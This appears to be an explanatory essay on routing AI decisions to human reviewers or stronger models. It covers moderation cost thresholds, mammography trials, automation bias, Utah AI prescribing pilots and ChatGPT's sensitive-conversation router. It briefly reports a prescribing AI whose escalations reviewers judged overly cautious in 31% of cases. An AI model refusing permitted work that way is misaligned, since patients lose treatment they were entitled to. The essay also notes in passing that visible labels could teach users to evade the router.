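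The text dataset, from OpenAI, has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each text-category pair counts as a separate decision. The 1,500 videos come from *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Zefr study. They are in 12 languages and fall into three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Children's content is included because some advertisers, such as alcohol brands, want to avoid advertising to children and are sometimes legally required to. An error on this dataset may therefore misplace an advertisement without harming the viewer.

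The table shows how well each method separated right decisions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Language model | Text: best simple signal | Text: predictor | Video: best simple signal | Video: predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
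| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | not tested | not tested | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On text, the predictor did better for all seven models, though barely for GPT-4o. On video, it did better for three models and worse for six, in some cases only slightly. Each video test set had only 45 errors, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

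Bachar and colleagues also report F1 scores, which look more impressive but have a high baseline. The score measures how well the predictor detects correct model decisions, and the model is right about 85% of the time in the test sets, so a system that trusted every decision would score about 92%. For GPT-4o on text, F1 rises from 84% to 91%. The predictor clearly beats the baseline for two of the seven models on text and for none of the nine on video.

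### When a review is worth its price

Bachar and colleagues price a review by the reviewer's time and hourly wage. They price an error by the business that Zefr would expect to lose when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. On these estimates, a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. Trusting every decision costs $42 on the videos, with 45 errors, and $127 on the texts, with 135, so an error costs about 94 cents and a review about 60. (An extended version of the paper gives 150 errors for the texts, but 135 fits the reported costs better.)

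The study prices every error at 94 cents, whether a harmless post is removed or a harmful one is left up. That may be a fair price for an advertisement shown beside an unsuitable video, but the study also applies it to texts, whose categories include self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity.

These prices determine the threshold. Let M be the cost of an error, R the cost of a review, p the chance that the model is right, and e the chance that the reviewer is wrong. The expected costs are

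trust the model: (1 − p) × M

ask a reviewer: R + e × M

so a review pays if

p < 1 − R/M − e

Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers catch every error, so e is zero and the threshold is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. The general loss function in *AI, Meet Human* (2024), an overview of systems that combine people and models, does include a penalty for the human's mistakes. Levi and colleagues report that when a senior colleague checked a sample of video labels from Zefr's own reviewers, the labels had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, which implies that roughly 3% were wrong. Including that error rate would lower the threshold to 0.33.

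A threshold of 0.36 is odd for a yes-or-no question. If the model has only a 36% chance of being right, the opposite answer has a 64% chance, and the operator can switch to it for free. Even an operator with no idea which answer is right can toss a coin, which costs 47 cents in expected errors, less than the 60 cents for a review. So at these prices, if the operator can trust the scores, a perfect reviewer is never worth paying for. Human review of a yes-or-no decision can save money only if it costs less than half as much as an error.

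### A caught error counted twice

The paper nonetheless reports large savings from human review. Its cost formula is

cost = M × missed errors + (R − M) × caught errors + R × unnecessary reviews

The second term subtracts M for every error that a reviewer catches. The formula also adds the full charge for every missed error, so a caught error counts twice, once because that charge disappears and again because M is subtracted. The subtraction would make sense if the formula measured the change from trusting every decision, but then missed errors should add nothing, because trusting every decision would miss them too.

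Under this formula, asking a reviewer costs R − (1 − p) × M, and a review appears to pay if

p < 1 − R/(2M)

which is 0.68. A decision with a 60% chance of being right would go to a reviewer for 60 cents, although trusting it would cost only 38 cents in expected errors. Bachar and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 and usually found the best one near 0.5, which matches neither 0.36 nor 0.68. Their training method may explain this. They removed some of the correct decisions from the training data and tried different weights for the rest, so the predictor's scores need not match the true chance of being right.

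The reported costs also look too low to be totals. With GPT-4o mini on the texts, the system sent 148 decisions to reviewers, which would cost about $89, but the paper gives a total of $38. The printed formula can produce such a figure because it adds the review cost to the $127 cost of trusting every model decision, then subtracts the value of the caught errors twice. For the result to be $38, the caught errors must be worth $89. Subtracting that amount only once gives a true total of $127, the same as without review, because the reviews cost as much as the errors they prevented.

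The next table applies the same correction to all seven models, assuming the reported costs follow the printed formula. Trusting every decision costs $127.

| Language model | Simple signal: reviews | Reported cost | Corrected cost | Predictor: reviews | Reported cost | Corrected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 331 | $132 | $229 | 148 | $38 | $127 |
| GPT-4o | 275 | $74 | $183 | 151 | $51 | $134 |
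| GPT-4.1 mini | 258 | $69 | $176 | 212 | $45 | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 315 | $122 | $219 | 227 | $77 | $170 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 248 | $74 | $175 | 162 | $41 | $133 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 297 | $97 | $201 | 238 | $69 | $170 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84 | $98 | $138 | 205 | $56 | $153 |

The predictor still costs less than the best simple signal for six of the seven models, so it seems better at choosing which cases to escalate. But none of the seven systems is cheaper than having no reviewers. On the videos, the corrected costs for the nine models run from about $42 to $64, and trusting every model decision costs $42. A lower threshold would escalate fewer decisions and might do better, but the paper doesn't report results for one.

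The extended version tests other prices while holding the threshold fixed. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues give relative costs of 78, 38 and 178 as the ratio of review cost to error cost rises from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.9. The fall from 78 to 38 can't be right, because if the same cases go to reviewers, a higher price per review can only raise the total. The test is therefore poor support for their claim that the conclusions hold at other prices. It also omits ratios below 0.4, where an error costs more than two and a half times as much as a review.

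### An error that costs a thousand reviews

Suppose instead that an error costs $600 and a review still costs 60 cents. With perfect reviewers, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999. By the calculation above, the GPT-4o mini system accepted about 750 text decisions without review, and about 40 of them were wrong. Those errors would cost about $24,000. Having people review all 900 or so decisions would cost about $540.

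At this price, the reviewers' accuracy matters far more than their fee. If they are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.969, a drop thirty times as large as the one their fee causes.

To automate any decisions under a 0.999 threshold, an operator needs evidence that the model gets fewer than one in a thousand of them wrong. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 test cases without an error. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. If one error turns up, the requirement rises to about 4,700 cases. A perfect score on 900 test cases would still be compatible with an error rate of 0.33%.

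A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, will usually fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. An operator who wants such a system to pass reliably needs a much larger sample and a rule that permits a few errors.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the model. Reviewers who are wrong 3% of the time would mark dozens of correct answers as errors in a sample of 3,000, and might miss some real errors. The operator would need several people to check each case, or at least each case where a reviewer disagrees with the model.

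All 3,000 must be cases the system would accept, because its accuracy on escalated cases is irrelevant here. The result is still an average, so a low error rate on the easiest cases can hide a higher one just above the threshold. As with Jung and colleagues' guarantee, rare categories also need their own samples. If one accepted case in a hundred concerns self-harm, a random sample would need about 300,000 accepted cases to include 3,000 about self-harm.

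### Ten cents a mistake

When errors are expensive, it is less clear why a small model should answer first. Zellinger and Thomson tested this in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They add the computing cost of a query, the expected cost of an error and the cost of any delay, all in dollars, then look for the cheapest system at each price of error.

Their large model was Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before it answers. They compared it with three cascades that escalated to Qwen3. Each cascade began with a different model: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1. The first model checked its own answer using the same yes-or-no method as Fanconi and van der Schaar's system. The questions came from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used 250 questions to choose the thresholds and 250 for the test.

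If delay cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than 10 cents. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a cascade saves so little per query. It is worth using only if

price of an error < saving per query ÷ extra errors per query

A cascade that saves a tenth of a cent per query but makes one extra error per hundred queries breaks even if each error costs 10 cents. (These figures are illustrative, not the paper's.) If each error costs $333, the same cascade saves $1 on a thousand queries and loses $3,330 to the extra errors.

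That $333 is Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for a medical diagnosis, although they also round it to "about $1,000". They multiply a $500,000 malpractice payout by a roughly one in 1,500 chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. Under this method, a patient who is harmed but never sues adds nothing to the estimate. The Zefr study has the same limitation, since it counts only the customers who leave. Both figures measure the operator's cost, and the person affected by the error may lose far more.

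The 10-cent result has exceptions. Qwen3 is slow, so a cascade that answers some questions with a faster model saves time. When a minute of waiting costs 50 cents, Qwen3 alone wins only once an error costs $10, and at $10 a minute, only once an error costs $1,000. The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B also beat Qwen3 in most settings, even when errors cost up to $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to how well Llama 3.1 405B detected its own mistakes. But the same model graded all the answers, using the answer key, and they acknowledge that this may have made it look better than it was. The test also had only 250 questions, so when errors cost $10,000, one more wrong answer adds $40 to the average cost per query. The ranking at high error prices could therefore depend on one or two questions.

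The price gap was also unusual. Qwen3 was the cheapest of the four models per token. Reasoning models still cost 10 to 100 times as much per question in this study because they generate so much text. A cascade built from models with different prices could have a different break-even point.

The result doesn't contradict Bouchard, who found that two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget. Bouchard held spending fixed, but someone who loses $333 on each error has good reason to raise the budget until the best model can answer every query.

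### When there aren't enough reviewers

Zellinger and Thomson's framework includes a price for abstention, but their experiments never send a question to a person. Their result is an argument against putting a small model in front of a large one. It does not show whether people should check the large model's answers, and the number of reviewers often limits how many answers can be checked.

In mid-2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is four million posts a month per reviewer, or about seven for every second of a full-time job. Reviewers could not check them all, however much weight is given to an error. A cascade is still useful because it determines which posts they review, and a more accurate first model leaves fewer errors for them to find.

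Under such a limit, each review uses paid reviewer time and can also cause harm by making another case wait. An operator should therefore rank cases by expected loss, which is the chance of an error times its cost. A 2% chance of a $10,000 error (an expected loss of $200) comes before a 40% chance of a $100 error ($40), but a confidence threshold would reverse that order.

Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time because both the flow of posts and the number of reviewers on duty change. Their algorithm sends a post to review if the total harm expected from a wrong automatic decision while the post stays relevant outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold for review rises as the queue grows. It also sends some posts to review mainly to collect labels. In simulations, the algorithm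 did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. The model assumes that a reviewer always finds the right answer.

A language model can also clear plainly harmless content so that people review only the rest. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) recommends this for queues that are mostly harmless, such as those made up of unreliable user reports. It also proposes moving severe threats to the front of the queue and asking for another human opinion when the model confidently disagrees with a reviewer.

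Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 98% of the risky Zefr videos, and 84% of the videos it flagged were risky. If reviewers had used it as a filter and checked only the flagged videos, they would have skipped about 540 of the 1,500 and missed about 16 risky ones. At Levi and colleagues' prices, 65 cents per human review and $56 in total for the model, the filter would have saved nearly $300. It would be worth using if a missed risky video costs less than about $18. In a queue with fewer risky videos, the filter would save more reviewing time and miss fewer risky videos.

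## Doctors as reviewers in breast screening and prescribing

The language-model studies described so far leave the human stage out, replace it with an answer key, or assume that reviewers are always right. Medicine has better evidence on human reviewers. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and the researchers followed the women to see which cancers screening had missed. Other researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice and measured how much worse their diagnoses became.

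### One radiologist or two

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. Half of the women in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) were screened this way. For the other half, software called Transpara scored each examination for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with low and intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a kind of image-recognition program, not a language model.

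The risk score works like a cascade's confidence score, except that the first stage is a radiologist rather than a model. Because a radiologist read every image, MASAI did not test an AI that clears anyone on its own.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist. If 90 of every 100 examinations need one reading and ten need two, radiologists do 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 they would do if each were read twice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials, reports an actual reduction of 44.2%.

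*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result in the *Lancet*. The team randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups in 2021 and 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis.

| Measure | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
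| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are new tumours, but others were already there and the radiologists missed them. Interval cancers are the closest thing in this trial to accepted errors. The researchers could count them because a missed cancer often causes symptoms and is then diagnosed, even if nobody doubted the original image. To count accepted errors in a language-model cascade, someone would have to find out what happened to the users whose answers no person had checked.

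The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, with "much worse" defined in advance as 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, which narrowly rules out a 20% increase. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so it does not show that AI reduced them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nonetheless reports it as a reduction that AI-supported screening achieved. The headline's claim about aggressive cancers calls for the same caution. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control group 89, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

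The increase in cancers found at screening is much better established. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that partway through the trial the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 for the first 80,033 women, a difference that chance could still have explained. In the full trial, the ratio of the rates was 1.29 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51).

Counting both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same number of tumours, so unless chance explains the gap, AI-supported screening found some that would otherwise have stayed hidden throughout the follow-up. These extra tumours all count towards the higher sensitivity. Many would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder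 to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing those leads to unnecessary treatment.

The trial also tested two changes at once, since the software both chose how many radiologists read each mammogram and helped them read it. That help may have made up for any harm done by the triage, so an operator who copied only the triage could not count on the same result.

### When the AI misses a cancer

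A reviewer who sees the AI's opinion can use it but may be misled by it. Researchers call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% and 20% correctly, respectively.

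AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a more recent study that used a real commercial product. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten mammogram readers examine the same images twice, six weeks apart, first without AI and then with it. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time when they had AI.

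Wrong warnings did not have the same effect as missing ones. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. This is a small pilot study, and the readers always did the AI round second, but it suggests that reviewers handle a false alarm much better than a missing one. This is a problem for cascades, because when a cascade accepts a wrong answer, it raises no alarm.

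In a system like MASAI's, one mistake by the AI can weaken human review in two ways. A low score for a woman with cancer removes the second radiologist, and the absence of a mark may make the first one less attentive. If two radiologists each found 71% of such cancers and their misses were independent, together they would find 92%, while a single radiologist influenced by the AI would find 39%. These figures are based on a test set full of cancers that the AI had missed, which are far rarer in practice. MASAI's overall result suggests that the AI's help on other images made up for such losses.

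One way to avoid the bias is to keep the AI's opinion from the reviewer. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus the AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The AI alone detected 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04). But two radiologists read every mammogram, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

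### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

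The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 for the leading diagnosis.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases had correct advice. If that group was as accurate on those three cases as the first group was overall (90.5%), its accuracy on the three with wrong advice must have been about 62%, since its overall average was about 76%.

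The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. But the two error rates give a rough idea of when a review helps. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, e₁ the chance that the doctor is wrong after correct advice, and e₂ the chance that the doctor is wrong after incorrect advice. Ignoring the doctor's fee, a review reduces errors if

p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂ < 1 − p

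With e₁ = 0.095 and e₂ = 0.38, this holds only if p is below about 0.87. If the AI is right more often than that, the doctors introduce more errors than they correct. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from 44 physicians and six fictional cases, some of the physicians ignored the AI, and all of them wrote their own diagnoses instead of approving or rejecting one. Doctors who only had to approve or reject an answer would probably replace fewer correct answers with wrong ones, but they might also approve more wrong answers.

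Bachar and colleagues' cost calculation for content moderation uses a single error rate for the reviewer, set to zero. A realistic calculation needs two rates, one for when the AI's advice is correct and one for when it is incorrect. The second matters most where the AI is often wrong, which are the cases a good cascade escalates.

### Escalating to a less accurate doctor

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and general physicians with access to reference materials were right 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

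If the AI passed its least certain cases to one of these physicians, who then decided alone, the system could easily become less accurate. The AI gets 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If it escalated 20 of those 100, a physician who is right 36% of the time would get about seven right and 13 wrong. Escalation would therefore help only if at least 13 of the AI's 17 errors were among those 20 cases.

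| AI errors among the 20 escalated cases | Correct diagnoses, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 17 (a perfect check) | 87 |
| 13 | 83 |
| 8 | 78 |
| 3 (about the same as choosing at random) | 73 |

Few confidence scores are that good. In Wang's test on financial questions, the best score found 45% of a model's errors when people reviewed 20% of its answers. A score that found 45% of the errors in these medical cases would find about eight, and escalation would lower accuracy from 83% to 78%.

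The calculation assumes that the physicians are equally accurate on every case. They may be more or less accurate on the cases that are difficult for the AI, and the two overall averages can't show which. Escalation could still be worthwhile if the physicians have information that the AI lacks, as the clinicians did in Oni and colleagues' study of cancer records. Doctors have no such advantage in simulated cases, because there is no patient to examine.

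The physicians in the study were also not the specialists, or teams of specialists, who usually handle such cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. An operator choosing human reviewers for very hard cases would need to know how accurate those specialists are. The simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a hospital study is planned.

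### Prescriptions without a visit to a doctor in Utah

Since October 2026, Nolla Health has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI assesses acne and issues the first prescription. The state waived some of its licensing rules for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which also specifies that the state does not endorse the product.

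*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which human review decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter rules for the first stage and somewhat different ones for the last. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. To leave that stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians over hundreds of cases, and the AI must not have missed any *hard stop*, a condition that requires it to block the case or hand it to a person. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month,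 as well as every case in which a patient reports harm.

The hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. They are fixed rules, so they still work when the AI is confident and wrong about the treatment. But they depend on correct information, so they won't apply if the AI mistakes severe acne for a mild case or a patient gives a false age.

The AI can prescribe only creams and gels with a low risk of harm, so an error that gets through review will usually do little damage. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause greater, less reversible harm. Patients pay from $4.99 a month, which can hardly cover two physicians checking every prescription, so the business presumably depends on reaching the later stages.

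An AI could meet the 95% requirement even if its true rate of disagreement with physicians is above 5%. If physicians disagree with the AI on five of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 10%, by the kind of calculation that Jung and colleagues used for AI judges. With the same share of disagreements over 500 cases, it could still be about 7%.

### What counts as agreement

Nolla's pilot is too new to have published results, but an older pilot in Utah shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between physicians and AI. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a physician reviewed every case during the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other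 9%, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the AI had been right. In all, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 97% is generous because a renewal needed only one physician's approval. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so if the first wrongly approved one, nobody else was there to catch the error. Nolla's rule that two physicians approve every prescription is better in this respect.

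The physicians also worked for Doctronic and reviewed the AI's recommendations instead of deciding independently, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has since begun an outside evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Doctronic's figures suggest that doctors disagree about renewals fairly often, which makes this finding less reassuring.

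The AI declined to renew the other 28% of prescriptions. Reviewers thought that 31% of its escalations were overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more. This could also let more wrong renewals through. To judge that risk, the company needs the error rate among borderline approvals under the new setting. Once physicians stop checking every case, the company can't get that rate from the escalated cases alone.

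A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions under stricter targets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI and its reviewers to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If Legion's reviewers disagreed with each other as often as Doctronic's, even a perfect AI would probably miss the first target, unless the reviewers deferred to it. Legion's narrower range of drugs may make agreement easier. But a high agreement target also gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object.

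In April, the licensing board called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended, saying it had learned of it only after the launch. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A physician still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how the AI would perform without one.

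### What a random sample can find

In the last stage of these pilots, most prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a physician's check, and auditors have to find the mistakes. A random audit can find errors in cases the AI accepted, because every accepted case has the same chance of review, whatever the AI's confidence. Escalation misses these errors because it sends reviewers only the cases where the AI's confidence is low.

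In the imaginary service described at the start, a change in the mix of queries tripled the small model's accepted errors, from 35 to 105 in 700 answers, without any visible sign. If reviewers had checked a random 10% of the accepted answers, they would have found an average of 3.5 errors before the change and 10.5 after it. Multiplying the number of errors found by ten gives an estimate of the total. A single sample of 70 answers could be misleading by chance, but a few such samples would make the rise clear.

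Targeted review finds more errors per hour when the targeting is good, as in the cancer-records study. But it can steer reviewers away from the mistakes the model was most confident about, as Llama's own estimate did in Wang's test. An operator can combine targeted review with a random sample, as long as errors from the two are counted separately. Otherwise the extra errors found by targeting will make the system look worse than it is.

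Auditing a sample of prescriptions measures errors but prevents few of them. A 10% audit misses nine in ten accepted errors and catches the rest only after the patient has the prescription. A physician can usually still correct a mistake involving an acne cream. If a drug can do serious harm within a day, the audit would come too late for that patient, though it could protect later ones.

An audit can also miss rare errors for a long time. If five of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a 10% audit has a 59% chance of finding none of them. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand requires checking thousands of cases, as the content moderation calculation showed. The operator could sample more heavily where a mistake would be worst, for example among patients who came close to a hard stop.

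The audit can also miss errors, because a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may approve it for the same reason that Chen's readers missed cancers. It would be better for physicians to assess the sampled patients without seeing the AI's decision, as the radiologists did in ScreenTrustCAD, and for a second physician to assess some of the cases where the first agreed with the AI. This takes longer than approving a finished prescription, but only for the sampled cases.

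Even a careful physician who reviews the file can't see what is missing from it, such as a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention. MASAI followed the women after screening, so it could find errors that were invisible at the time. Utah relies partly on reports to find such errors. Severe reactions must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription. But a patient whose rash was wrongly treated as acne may stop using the cream and see another doctor without telling Nolla or the state.

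## ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations to other models and to human reviewers

The systems described so far usually escalate a query because a model may get the answer wrong. ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, also escalates messages because the writer may be in danger or may endanger others. OpenAI's software can switch the conversation to another model, which writes the next reply. Separately, it can flag the conversation for human reviewers, who don't answer the user but can close the account or have the company call the police.

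### The router that came with GPT-5

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 as a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of both models answer instead.

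OpenAI keeps training the router on when users switch models themselves, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The first two signals, like RouteLLM's votes, record what users like. This is a weakness because a person with a delusion may well prefer a reply that agrees with it. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

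GPT-5's router broke on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that the outage had lasted part of the day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". To users, a fault like this looks like a bad model. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had also used a router.

The next version, GPT-5.1 Auto, still routed each query. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped the automatic switching for users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, who got the fast model unless they chose a reasoning model.

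### Escalating because of risk

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (late August 2025) that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI also said that some content had got past its filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

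A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

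Routing usually escalates queries that are difficult, but the reason to escalate a sensitive message is the harm that a bad reply could do. "I don't think I can do this any more" is easy to answer fluently, and a small model would probably do so with high confidence. A router based on difficulty would leave the message with the small model, and a cascade based on confidence would accept the reply. RouteLLM's recommended router, which had no rule for escalating potential harm, sent nearly all harmful requests to the model that complied with them.

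The decision can be written as a rule. Let s be the chance that the writer is at risk, b₁ and b₂ the chances that the current model and the safer model would respond badly to such a person, H the harm from a bad response, and c the cost of switching. Switching pays if

s × (b₁ − b₂) × H > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 2%, b₁ is 10%, b₂ is 4% and a bad response does $10,000 of harm. Switching then prevents $12 of expected harm and costs a few cents in extra computing, so it is worth doing even though 49 of every 50 people affected were never at risk. As in Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule, the benefit depends on the difference between the two models.

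The cost c also includes the annoyance of users who didn't want to be switched to another model. When OpenAI began testing the system in September 2025, users who had chosen the older GPT-4o objected that another model was answering them without notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switches models one message at a time, that the change is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model "when asked" (Willison, 2025).

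Telling users about a switch only when they ask is weak notice, because only someone who already suspects a switch will ask. OpenAI had announced the plan in its September post, but a user could easily have missed it. A visible label on each switched reply would solve this, but a distressed person might learn from it that software had classified them as distressed, and people who want to evade the system would learn which phrasings trigger it.

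### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). An undesired response is one that doesn't fully follow the company's guidelines for such conversations.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
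| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses on hard cases, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses on a hard automated test, August | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable responses on the same test, October | 92% | 91% | 97% |

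The rise from 27% to 92% overstates the improvement. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A model tested on its own known failures will score badly, and its successor will look better partly for that reason. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. On the hard requests for self-harm instructions, 11% of the October model's responses still broke policy, down from 19.5%.

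The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated grading, but the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

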